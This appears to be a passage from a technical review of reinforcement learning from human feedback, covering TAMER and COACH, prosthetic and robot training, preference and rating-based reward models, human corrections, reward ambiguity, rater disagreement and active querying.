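TAMER relies on the assumption that a given action in a given state deserves the same score whenever it happens. Knox and Stone doubted this themselves, and suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption with online volunteers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route without stepping on green squares. The volunteers scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. They were split into groups, and for two rounds each group saw a dog that behaved badly (it walked over the green), passably (it took a detour) or well. In the third round every dog took the detour.

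The first step of that detour was identical in all three groups, but its average score was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. So people judge an action against what came before it, and if a model assumes that each action has a fixed score, its training data will contain contradictory labels.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. The dog experiment only partly supports this. When a passable dog took its usual detour, it did no better or worse than before, so its advantage was about zero. Yet it received the lowest average score. The volunteers may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

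Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the press directly as the advantage, so the person replaces the critic. A positive press makes the recent action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, by an amount proportional to the press.

The difference between these readings matters a lot in practice. Take the car at the junction again, with made-up average returns of 2 for pulling out, 6 for creeping forward and 8 for waiting. Suppose each press counts as +1 and quick presses add up. At first the car nearly always pulls out. On the rare occasions when it creeps forward, the passenger gives +4, and when it waits, +6. These are the advantages of those actions. After some training the car waits nine times out of ten. When it waits again, the passenger expects it and presses only once, giving +1. Three learners could interpret this press differently.

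| The learner reads +1 as | What it calculates | What the car does next |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Waiting was slightly better than usual, so its probability rises from 90% to 90.1% | Waits |
| Value | Waiting is worth 1, not 6, so the estimate moves halfway, to 3.5 | Creeps forward, which still stands at 4 |
| Reward | Each moment of waiting earns 1, so waiting for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Never leaves the junction |

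The first row assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and that the other two actions are equally likely. The last row assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and that creeping forward ends the wait and earns its +4 only once. A real passenger would soon stop rewarding a car that would not move, but a reward model fitted to the earlier presses could keep predicting +1 at every step.

The mistake in the middle row has happened on a real robot. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded staying with many rapid presses. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still in front of both objects, they gave it a single press, and it drove off. The small reward had lowered the predicted score for staying, so that it was now less than the score for moving. COACH does not have this problem, because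 any positive press strengthens the behaviour.

The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH it learned five behaviours, such as following the ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. COACH treated each button press as if it had come six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and let the trainer choose how far back its effect reached. Credit from an ordinary press halved with about every half-second further back, while a special +4 button credited several minutes of behaviour almost evenly. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, so the test is weak evidence of how well an amputee or a car owner would do.

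Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) proved in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that a modified COACH converges whether the feedback is a reward, a verdict of right or wrong, or an advantage, as long as the trainer is consistent. Their proof also explains what went wrong in the junction example. The algorithm adds up later presses as if they were rewards. If the presses are true advantages, this does no harm on average, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average out to zero. But that holds only while the person keeps adjusting to the current policy. If a model stores a press and applies it after the policy has changed, the advantage is out of date. Anyone who trains a reward model on live approval therefore needs to know how the learner was behaving when the person gave each label.

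### Steering and scoring at the same time

The user in the 2011 arm experiment only had to watch and score, because the muscle signals came from a recording. An amputee training a real prosthesis would also have to control the limb. Mathewson and Pilarski tested doing both at once with one healthy 28-year-old man and Nao, a small humanoid robot. One of the robot's arms followed a programmed movement, and the learning algorithm had to make the elbow of the other arm copy it. The man wore an armband that measured his forearm muscle signals. He flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the movement while pressing keys to score the result.

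Learning from human reward alone gave the worst results over the 40,000 training steps, which took about 20 minutes. In simulation, adding human presses to a formula that rewarded the correct angle gave better results than using the formula alone. Mathewson and Pilarski describe the double task as mentally demanding, and warn that distraction or confusion about what a press means can make the scores unreliable. They did not measure this burden, and their study had one participant, so it cannot show how much the burden varies between people.

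The evidence on fatigue is also thin. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in several earlier studies gave less and less feedback as training went on. The trainers may have been tired, or they may have seen no need to keep praising behaviour the learner had already mastered. Silence alone does not show the learner which is true. TAMER ignores silence because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, whereas the arm's algorithm treated it as a reward of zero and kept learning from it.

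Pilarski and colleagues explain that when a user stops rewarding a familiar movement, the critic's predictions start to fail, the bell curves widen and the arm's movements vary more. This is useful if the user wants a different movement, but if the user is just tired or inconsistent for a long time, a steady arm may become unsteady. Engineers could switch learning off after training, but the arm would then stop adapting to changes in the user's muscles.

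*Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, a follow-up by Mathewson and Pilarski, used a simulated trainer and varied how often it gave feedback, how often the feedback was correct and how slowly it faded. They added the feedback to a reward calculated by a formula and measured how far the elbow was from its target, in radians, over the last 5,000 of 10,000 steps.

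| Condition | Chance of feedback per step | Chance it is correct | Fraction kept each step | Average error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | – | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 60 |
| Best settings | 6% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 7 |
| Worst settings | 9% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.38 ± 0.18 | 4 |

At face value, well-timed feedback nearly halves the error and badly timed feedback is worse than none. The data support little beyond the first claim. The worst result comes from four runs with a standard error of 0.18, so it may not differ from the result without feedback. The best result was selected from many combinations, which exaggerates the benefit. It is also reported for a 6 per cent chance of feedback, although Mathewson and Pilarski list only 3, 5 and 9 per cent as tested.

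Another odd result is that feedback was right only 60 per cent of the time in the best settings, but 90 per cent of the time in the worst. The fading may explain this. If each step keeps 0.9 of the previous reward, one press eventually adds up to ten times its value, compared with twice its value at 0.5. Frequent presses that each count tenfold could outweigh the formula. Choosing how long to stretch a press therefore also affects how much weight the person gets.

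### One score for a whole movement

Scoring complete movements gives the person more time to judge. Jagodnik and colleagues did this for a controller that moves a paralysed person's own arm by stimulating its muscles electrically. They tested it on a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles, and weakened three of the muscles by half to imitate the wasting that follows paralysis. The controller set the stimulation of all six muscles every 20 milliseconds.

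Ten able-bodied people watched animations of the arm reaching for a target. Each reach lasted two seconds, or 100 steps, and the viewer then had up to four seconds to score it from −2 (very poor) to +2 (very good). The learner added the score to a reward calculated from muscle effort and distance from the target. Each person rated 500 reaches in about an hour and did this five times.

On 500 new reaches, the controllers trained with human scores got the hand to the target and kept it there 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a standard controller with fixed settings. Jagodnik and colleagues also trained controllers with a simple rule that gave scores from −2 to +2 according to whether the hand stayed on target and how far it overshot. These controllers succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, so human scores worked but were not needed for this measure of success. People may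 have judged qualities that the rule did not score, such as whether the movement looked natural, but the tests did not measure those.

Four of the experiment's ten raters scored generously and six more harshly. Three gave lower average scores in the last session than in the first, although the controllers had improved, perhaps because these raters had raised their standards. Each person also rated the same 50 recorded reaches ten times, and those who scored them more consistently did not train better controllers. Jagodnik and colleagues infer that the algorithm can learn despite inconsistent scores, though ten raters are too few to rule out an effect of consistency.

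Scoring whole movements solves the problem of reaction time but makes credit assignment harder, since one number covers 100 sets of muscle commands. It is also slow, as an hour of rating covered less than 17 minutes of movement. Jagodnik and colleagues do not expect patients to score everything their arm does, because that would leave little time for daily life. They suggest training the controller first in simulation with computed scores, then letting the patient adjust it by giving occasional scores. They had not yet tried this with paralysed people, whose arms may behave differently from the simulated one.

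### What a substitute for constant scoring has to do

A reward model, or anything else that takes over from a person who scores continuously, has to meet several requirements:

1. It must generalise from few labels. The bowling trainers labelled about one step in 25, and the arm's user could have labelled at most about one in 400.
2. It must assign credit to the right actions, including when one score covers a whole movement.
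3. It must tolerate delay and error. Reaction times vary with the task, and people sometimes press the wrong key or let their attention wander.
4. It must stay accurate as the learner's behaviour changes. New behaviour leads to states that nobody has labelled, and it also changes what people mean by "good".
5. It must cover rare dangers. Knox and Stone point out that a car should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers, but a person who scores live behaviour can condemn a crash only after it has happened.
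6. It must allow for differences between people. In Mountain Car, learners with the five best trainers consistently beat the standard learners, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the better-tuned one. Two users may also want different things from the same arm.
7. It must cope where people cannot judge. Knox and Stone left open what to do when the trainer cannot see the behaviour or its results come late. A passenger, for instance, may never notice that a turn forced a driver two cars back to brake.

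## Choosing the form of judgement and fitting a reward model

People can judge behaviour by marking it good or bad, picking the better of two clips (short stretches of behaviour, usually a second or more), giving a rating, or taking the controls and doing it differently. A reward model has to produce a number for every state-action pair, and none of these judgements provides one. Engineers therefore use a formula for how likely a person would be to give each answer if a particular reward were the true one. They then fit the reward model to make the answers people gave as likely as possible.

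### From a judgement to a probability

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula can cover nearly all of these judgements. They treat each judgement as a choice among options, and each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. The person tends to choose the option with the highest reward but sometimes slips:

P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all options

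R is the total reward of the behaviour an option represents, and exp(x) means e (about 2.72) to the power x. The *rationality coefficient*, β (beta), sets how reliable the person is. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best option when β is large.

When someone compares two clips, the options are simply the clips. The formula then becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

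P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

This is an S-shaped *logistic* curve that depends only on the difference between the two sums. Chess ratings work much the same way, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The options behind a good/bad mark are less obvious. In Jeon and colleagues' version, "good" stands for what the robot did and "bad" for what the person had expected it to do. The probability of a "good" is then the same logistic function of the difference between what the two are worth. Suppose β is 1 and a left turn is worth 2. A passenger who expected a turn worth 1 will mark it good 73 per cent of the time. Once the car has improved and the passenger expects a turn worth 2, the same turn gets a "good" only half the time. This fits the earlier finding that trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does.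 A simpler logistic model would replace the expectation with a fixed threshold, but it would again assume that an action deserves the same mark whenever it happens.

The drawback is that engineers have to guess which options each person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead engineers to infer the wrong reward. Comparisons avoid this problem because both options are on the screen.

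Jeon and colleagues also show how much each kind of judgement can rule out. Their robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and its reward depends on three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person who never errs prefers a path around the rug to one across it, this rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration rules out more, because the person has implicitly preferred it to every other path, including those that miss the goal. But if engineers treat judgements as certain, one mistaken answer permanently excludes the true reward, whereas assigning probabilities to the possible rewards allows later answers to outweigh the mistake.

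### Two short clips at a time

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but mostly on small problems and with rewards built from hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks instead, and applied them to simulated robots and to Atari games. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
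2. The software took pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better one.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

None of the three had to wait for the others. The person could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. If they said they could not compare the clips, the software dropped the pair.

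To see how one answer changes the reward model, take the car at the junction again. In clip 1 it waits for a gap, and in clip 2 it creeps into the oncoming lane. Suppose the model's predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. With β = 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close the clips are, such as pressing the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which gives

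0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

Training tries to reduce the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The loss is about 0.35 (−ln 0.71) if the person prefers clip 1 and about 1.23 (−ln 0.29) if they prefer clip 2.

Training raises the preferred clip's sum and lowers the other's. The arithmetic is simplest without the error term, because the gradient for each sum then has a size of one minus the probability the model assigned to the human's answer. The last two columns use a step size of 1 and assume that training can change the two sums directly.

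| The person prefers | Loss | Push on each sum | New sums | New probability for clip 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 2.27 and 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Clip 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.27 and 1.73 | 0.39 |

The prediction changes little after an expected answer but can reverse after a surprising one. Training changes the network's weights, so predictions for similar moments in other clips also change. A few hundred answers can therefore affect predictions for millions of unlabelled steps.

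The error term matters most when the sums for the two clips are far apart. Suppose they differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key. Without the term, the loss is 10 and the push is almost 1, the largest possible. With it, the loss cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3, and the push falls below 0.001, so the mistake has almost no effect on the model.

Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them. They also used disagreement among the networks to choose which clips to show next, though this worsened performance in some tasks.

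Paid contractors took three to five seconds per query on average, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, learners trained with 700 comparisons, which take about 47 minutes at four seconds each, nearly matched learners that received the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as answers computed from the true reward, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture. However, the human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

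The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the learners improved in most of the seven games but often did worse than learners trained on the real score. In Q*bert, they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, they did better than a learner trained on the score with a similar algorithm, because the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, while the score rewarded only successful overtaking.

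The method also worked where there was no reward formula to match. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. Another program learned to keep pace with traffic in Enduro from about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of practice. Labelling all those frames at 0.8 seconds each would have taken 37 days. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for a day's computing, so human time was no longer much more expensive than machine time.

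Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using computed answers in place of human ones. When they replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, performance dropped sharply, and they would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up for it. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole attempts, using less than ten times the human time.

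When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, for instance, some learners learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on and on. The early clips could not have shown this behaviour because the untrained policy was not yet good enough to produce it. Comparisons therefore have to continue as the policy changes, although they can become less frequent. In these experiments, the rate of queries halved each time the length of training doubled.

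In another test, the reward model was trained on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. An exact total contains more information, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the size of the rewards varied too much for the network to predict it well. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither form was consistently better. More informative labels are therefore not always easier for a network to learn from, which complicates the case for ratings.

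### What a rating adds

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a comparison gives at most one *bit* of information, the amount in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. They also note that someone who sees two bad clips can call them equal but cannot say that both are bad. Ratings can express this, and a five-level scale can give up to 2.3 bits per rating.

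Information has to be weighed against the time it takes to give. The table combines times from several experiments.

| Judgement | Human time | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or allowing one frame of Pong | 0.8 seconds | About 0.05 bits on average, if 1 frame in 166 needs blocking |
| Comparing two clips | 3 to 5 seconds | At most 1 bit |
| Rating a two-second arm movement on five levels | About 7 seconds | At most 2.3 bits |
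| Correcting a robot | As long as the person holds the controls | An alternative action at every step, which may or may not be better |

Marks are quick to give, but when nearly all of them are the same, most carry very little information. Comparisons yield roughly 0.25 bits a second and ratings roughly 0.3. The tasks and the people differed, so these figures don't show which is more efficient.

It is also less clear how to fit a rating than a comparison. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use the squared error:

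loss = (rating − sum of predicted rewards)²

This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which the rater may not have intended. An older method divides the range of predicted returns into bands, one for each rating. Kharyal and colleagues show that this pulls the predicted returns of all clips with the same rating towards the middle of their band. If "good" covers predicted returns from 0.67 to 1, for example, training pushes the prediction for every good clip towards about 0.83, even if some clips are much better than others.

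Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted return and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = 0.67

To reduce it, training has to raise the first clip's predicted return above the third's. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the network usually leaves them unchanged and provides no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the predicted returns.

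Since only the order of the levels matters, they can be unevenly spaced and can change during training. In their simulated experiments, Kharyal and colleagues used several levels to distinguish between bad clips early on, then merged those levels as the policy improved. Changing the levels this way suits raters who raise their standards over time.

R4 learned faster than all four rival methods in three of six simulated robot tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Three of the rivals used comparisons between two clips. Kharyal and colleagues allowed each method the same number of labels, so these three saw twice as many clips and still did no better. However, a program gave all the labels.

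Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate 100 clips of one or both of two simulated robots. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, from 4 to 12, and some put only one clip in a level. With these ratings, R4 did better than the older rating method and only slightly worse than it had with simulated ratings. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but none of them gave comparisons, so this doesn't show that ratings are easier. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, while an earlier study cited by Kharyal and colleagues found that ratings took less mental effort. Which is easier may depend on whether raters already have a clear standard in mind. For example, they can easily score whether a movement is on target, but may find it easier to judge whether it looks natural by comparing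 it with another.

Metz and colleagues compared six forms of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten simulated environments. No form was best in every environment, but descriptions of what kinds of state and action are good generally performed better than the others. Each description in the experiment gave the average true reward of a group of similar state-action pairs, a number that no passenger or amputee could supply. Results like these indicate how useful each form would be if people gave it perfectly, so they cannot show which form to ask real people for.

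### Corrections that may not be better

A person who takes over from a robot shows it an alternative, which a mark or a rating doesn't do. If the person had to step in anyway, the label takes no extra time. Jeon and colleagues treat an improved path as the winner of a comparison with the robot's original path, so the Bradley-Terry model applies unchanged. If someone pushes a robot arm mid-movement, the software can work out a smooth path that passes through the new position and stays close to the original path. The software then treats this path as the one the person prefers to those that other pushes would have produced.

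All of this assumes that the person's action is better. Metz and colleagues ensured this in their simulations by keeping only corrections that earned a higher return than the original. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested the assumption with eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, and took over when it seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The researchers then compared each human action with the robot's, using the action-values of a separately trained expert policy. The human action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and the lower figure is barely above chance. In 30 per cent of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal.

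The action-values reflect only how soon the robot would finish the task, and they are learned estimates. Slowing the arm down to be gentle would count as a mistake. Participants may also have been following a different plan that would have worked, such as gripping an object from the other side. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence of how well the participants understood the task than of how risky it is to treat each of their actions as correct.

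The timing of corrections is also hard to interpret. People tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while, and the robot's action at that moment was no worse than at other times. A model that penalises the last action before a takeover may therefore penalise the wrong one. The same uncertainty applies when drivers take over from self-driving cars.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints. Their learner still receives a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for each step at which a person was in control. It also imitates the human actions a little. Learning algorithms pass value back from later states to earlier ones. If they passed the bonus back too, the learner would assign a high value to getting stuck, since a rescue usually follows. Their method, Q-OIL, prevents this with two critics. The optimistic critic adds the bonus to the current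 step only, and takes its estimate of everything after that step from a second critic trained without the bonus. When the researchers merged the two critics, larger bonuses made the learner worse.

On a real two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven attempts out of ten, compared with three for the competing method. People also controlled the robot for a smaller share of the training. So corrections can be very useful even when many of them are wrong, as long as the learner can check them against something else. Here the learner had a signal of whether the robot had completed the task, but no such signal is available for whether a car is courteous at a junction.

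### Many rewards fit the same answers

Even perfect comparisons would not fully determine the reward. If engineers add 5 to the reward for every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, but if an attempt ends when the car clears the junction, the extra 5 per step rewards the car for waiting as long as possible. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings from their tasks and shifting the predicted rewards to average zero.

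The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities. This matters when engineers add the learned reward to another one, such as a fixed penalty for collisions, because they have to decide how much courtesy is worth a given risk. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that estimating β requires a calibration task for which the true reward is known.

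A third gap is that a comparison doesn't show how reward is divided among the steps within a clip. If a four-step clip has a sum of 2, each step may be worth 0.5, or the first may be worth 2 and the rest nothing. It helps that similar moments turn up in many clips. If clips with hard braking usually lose, whatever else they contain, training will assign the low reward to the braking. This fails when two things always occur together. If the car only brakes hard near lorries, the labels can't show whether people dislike the braking or the lorries. Kaufmann and colleagues report that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to such *causal confusion* because each label contains so little information.

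Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) try two remedies in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. One is *regularisation*, an extra term in the loss that favours simpler solutions. Their term is the average squared reward plus the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. The two possibilities for the four-step clip compare as follows.

| Rewards of the four steps | Average squared reward | Average squared change | Total |
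|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

Both fit the comparison equally well, so training leans towards the even spread. This preference is an assumption made by the engineers, which no rater stated. It seems reasonable for smooth driving but would be wrong for a collision, where almost everything depends on one moment.

Their other remedy is to ask people why they preferred a clip. Raters watched pairs of routes by a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". Nayak and colleagues trained the reward network to predict the reasons as well as the preference, which should make it rely more on the features that people cared about. They collected 350 comparisons with reasons and combined the learned reward with a hand-written one for reaching the goal safely. Three people then judged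 the resulting routes without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results when the learned reward had a weight of 0.2.

| What the reward model trained on | Attempts that reached the goal | How often the judges preferred the route |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

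Reasons made a large difference to the judges' preferences, but regularisation alone did better and took no human time. With a weight of 0.1, combining preferences, reasons and regularisation gave the highest success rate, 78.3 per cent, against 75.0 per cent for regularisation without reasons. These differences are small for an experiment of this size. On this evidence, engineers should try regularisation before asking raters for explanations.

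More basically, people may not judge clips by adding up rewards at all. Suppose a clip ends just as the car pulls out in front of a lorry. Nothing bad has happened yet, so the sum of rewards may still be high, but a passenger knows what comes next and will reject the clip. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a proposal by Knox and colleagues to replace the summed reward with *regret*, which measures how much worse the actions in a clip were than the best ones available. Knox and colleagues proved that regret can identify the reward in cases where sums cannot, and found that the resulting policies fit human preferences better. However, regret depends on the best possible policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

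### When a judgement depends on what came before

The models so far give a state-action pair the same reward regardless of what came before it. But a passenger may forgive the first hard brake and not the third. Researchers call a reward *non-Markovian* if it depends on history that the current state leaves out.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a memory, h, to the reward model. The score of a whole attempt becomes

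G = the sum of R(state, action, h) over all steps

and h changes after every step according to a rule that the model also has to learn. The memory can stand for something in the surroundings that the person noticed and the state omits, or for something in the person, such as growing irritation.

The training data contain one score for each attempt and none for the individual steps. This is a *multiple-instance learning* problem, in which labels apply to "bags" of items and the model must learn what each item contributed. Early and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It predicts a reward for each step and is trained to make the sum of these rewards match the attempt's score. The network therefore learns how to divide the score among the steps and, at the same time, how a step's reward depends on what came before.

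In one task, a learner moves around a flat space and earns a reward in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The state contains only the learner's position, so a model without memory has to give the treasure zone the same reward with or without the key. Its average squared error in predicting the total score was 7.76, compared with between 0.36 and 0.49 for three models with memory. In a harder task, a simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Only learners trained with the memory model that was most accurate on average across the tasks reliably learned to hover.

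The policy also needs the memory, because position alone does not determine whether the agent should head for the key or the treasure. Learners without this information did poorly. Early and colleagues therefore pass h to the policy as part of the state.

A program computed all the scores in these experiments, so the experiments do not show whether the method can capture a real person's irritation. Early and colleagues did test the method with errors, which they introduced by swapping scores between attempts. On nearly every measure, the model that was best on average stayed more accurate than the memoryless model was with perfect scores until they had swapped at least 30 per cent of the scores. Real raters' errors may follow patterns that random swaps do not imitate.

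History also affects the choice of clip length. A rater who sees two seconds of driving cannot know that a hard brake is the third of the journey. A clip of the whole journey would show this, but it takes much longer to watch, and the model must then divide one judgement among thousands of steps. If engineers already know what matters, such as the number of recent hard brakes, adding it to the state is simpler.

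### When raters disagree

Different people often give different answers to the same query. Most figures on how often they agree come from work on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two such projects. In one, on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another in about 73 per cent of comparisons. In the other, on following instructions, screened raters agreed at almost the same rate. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every query were equally hard and raters answered independently, 73 per cent agreement would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer about 84 per cent of the time.

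Some disagreement comes from carelessness. The Bradley-Terry model can allow for this by giving each rater their own β. Suppose a careful rater has a β of 2, a hurried one has a β of 0.5, and the predicted sums for two clips differ by 1. The careful rater should then choose the clip with the higher sum 88 per cent of the time, and the hurried rater 62 per cent. If both choose the other clip, the careful rater's answer has nearly six times as strong an effect on the predicted sums during fitting. Assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random is a cruder correction, since it is the same for every rater. Doubtful labels can also be thrown out, but in the summarisation project this generally did not improve the reward model.

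Other disagreement comes from people wanting different things. Suppose 70 per cent of passengers prefer a car that waits for a large gap and 30 per cent prefer one that goes sooner. With β = 1, a single reward model fits these answers best when it gives waiting a reward 0.85 higher than going. This difference reproduces the split correctly, but a policy that maximises the reward will wait every time, so the minority never gets what it wants. More labels would make the estimate of the split more precise but would not change what the policy does.

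Kaufmann and colleagues describe several alternatives, such as fitting a separate reward model for each person and then deciding how to combine them, or fitting a mixture of a few models that represent different groups. A separate model suits a prosthetic arm because only one person uses the arm, although that person may then have to provide most of the labels. A car's passengers could each have their own model too, but the turn also affects the oncoming driver who has to brake, and nobody has asked for that driver's judgement.

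## Deciding which moments to ask about

If a passenger spends an hour judging clips of empty roads, the resulting reward model will be very different from one based on an hour of clips showing narrow gaps in traffic. Engineers can pick the moments themselves, pick them at random or let the learner choose. But a learner that isn't penalised for asking has no incentive to skip any moment.

### Paying to see the reward

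In *active reinforcement learning*, as Krueger and colleagues define it, every question has a price. At each step the learner picks an action and also decides whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward costs c, a fixed amount greater than zero. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the quantity that the learner tries to make large as

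return = the sum of (rₜ − c × iₜ) over all steps

where iₜ is 1 if the learner pays to see the reward at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards it never sees still count. A car that cuts someone up without asking has been just as rude as one that asks.

The cost c converts human effort into the same units as the reward, so someone has to decide how much reward an hour of a person's time is worth. If c is tiny, the learner may as well ask every time. If c is large compared with anything the learner could gain by asking, it should never ask and instead rely on its existing estimates. Schulze and Evans give the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments looks very small, and at some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money.

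To simplify the problem, Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward arrives immediately and that the learner can ask only about what it is doing now. Neither assumption suits a prosthetic arm that acts 200 times a second, far faster than anyone can judge its actions.

### Why small differences cost so much

A penalty for asking makes even the simplest learning problem, the *multi-armed bandit*, harder. A bandit has a single state and a few actions ("arms"), each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average. The *regret* after n steps is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm and never asking. In the active version, it also includes the penalties for queries. Krueger and colleagues explain that the worst-case regret grows as n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and as n^(2/3) in an active one.

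A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. To tell apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ, a learner needs about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the total loss from learning which arm is better is about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. A learner that never finds out loses up to nΔ over n tries. Regret is largest when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, where it is about √n.

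In the active bandit, every observation costs c, even when the learner is trying the better arm. Identifying the better arm therefore costs about c/Δ², which equals nΔ, the regret from choosing the worse arm at every step, when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3). The regret is then about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). With c = 1 and a million steps, that is roughly 10,000, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary bandit. An ordinary learner loses little by investigating a small difference because each mistake is small, whereas asking a person takes the same time however small the difference.

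### Rules that never ask, or stop too soon

In an active bandit, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good, but it is hard to know when to stop. A learner that skips a question knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use an answer, so asking can only become less worthwhile.

A greedy rule requests another answer only if that answer alone could be worth the effort of getting it. Suppose passengers have approved of one way of merging in 8 rides out of 10, and of another in 6 out of 10. If the next passenger approves of the second way, its average rises to 7 out of 11, or 64 per cent. If the next passenger dislikes the first way, its average falls to 8 out of 11, or 73 per cent. Neither answer changes which way looks better, so a greedy rule values both at zero and stops, even though a difference of two rides in ten could easily be chance. The second way would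 need 11 approvals in a row to overtake the first, and the rule doesn't calculate the value of 11 answers together.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*, estimates how many queries it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best. The learner makes a query if the total cost of these queries is less than a fixed multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In their bandit experiments, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to different query costs.

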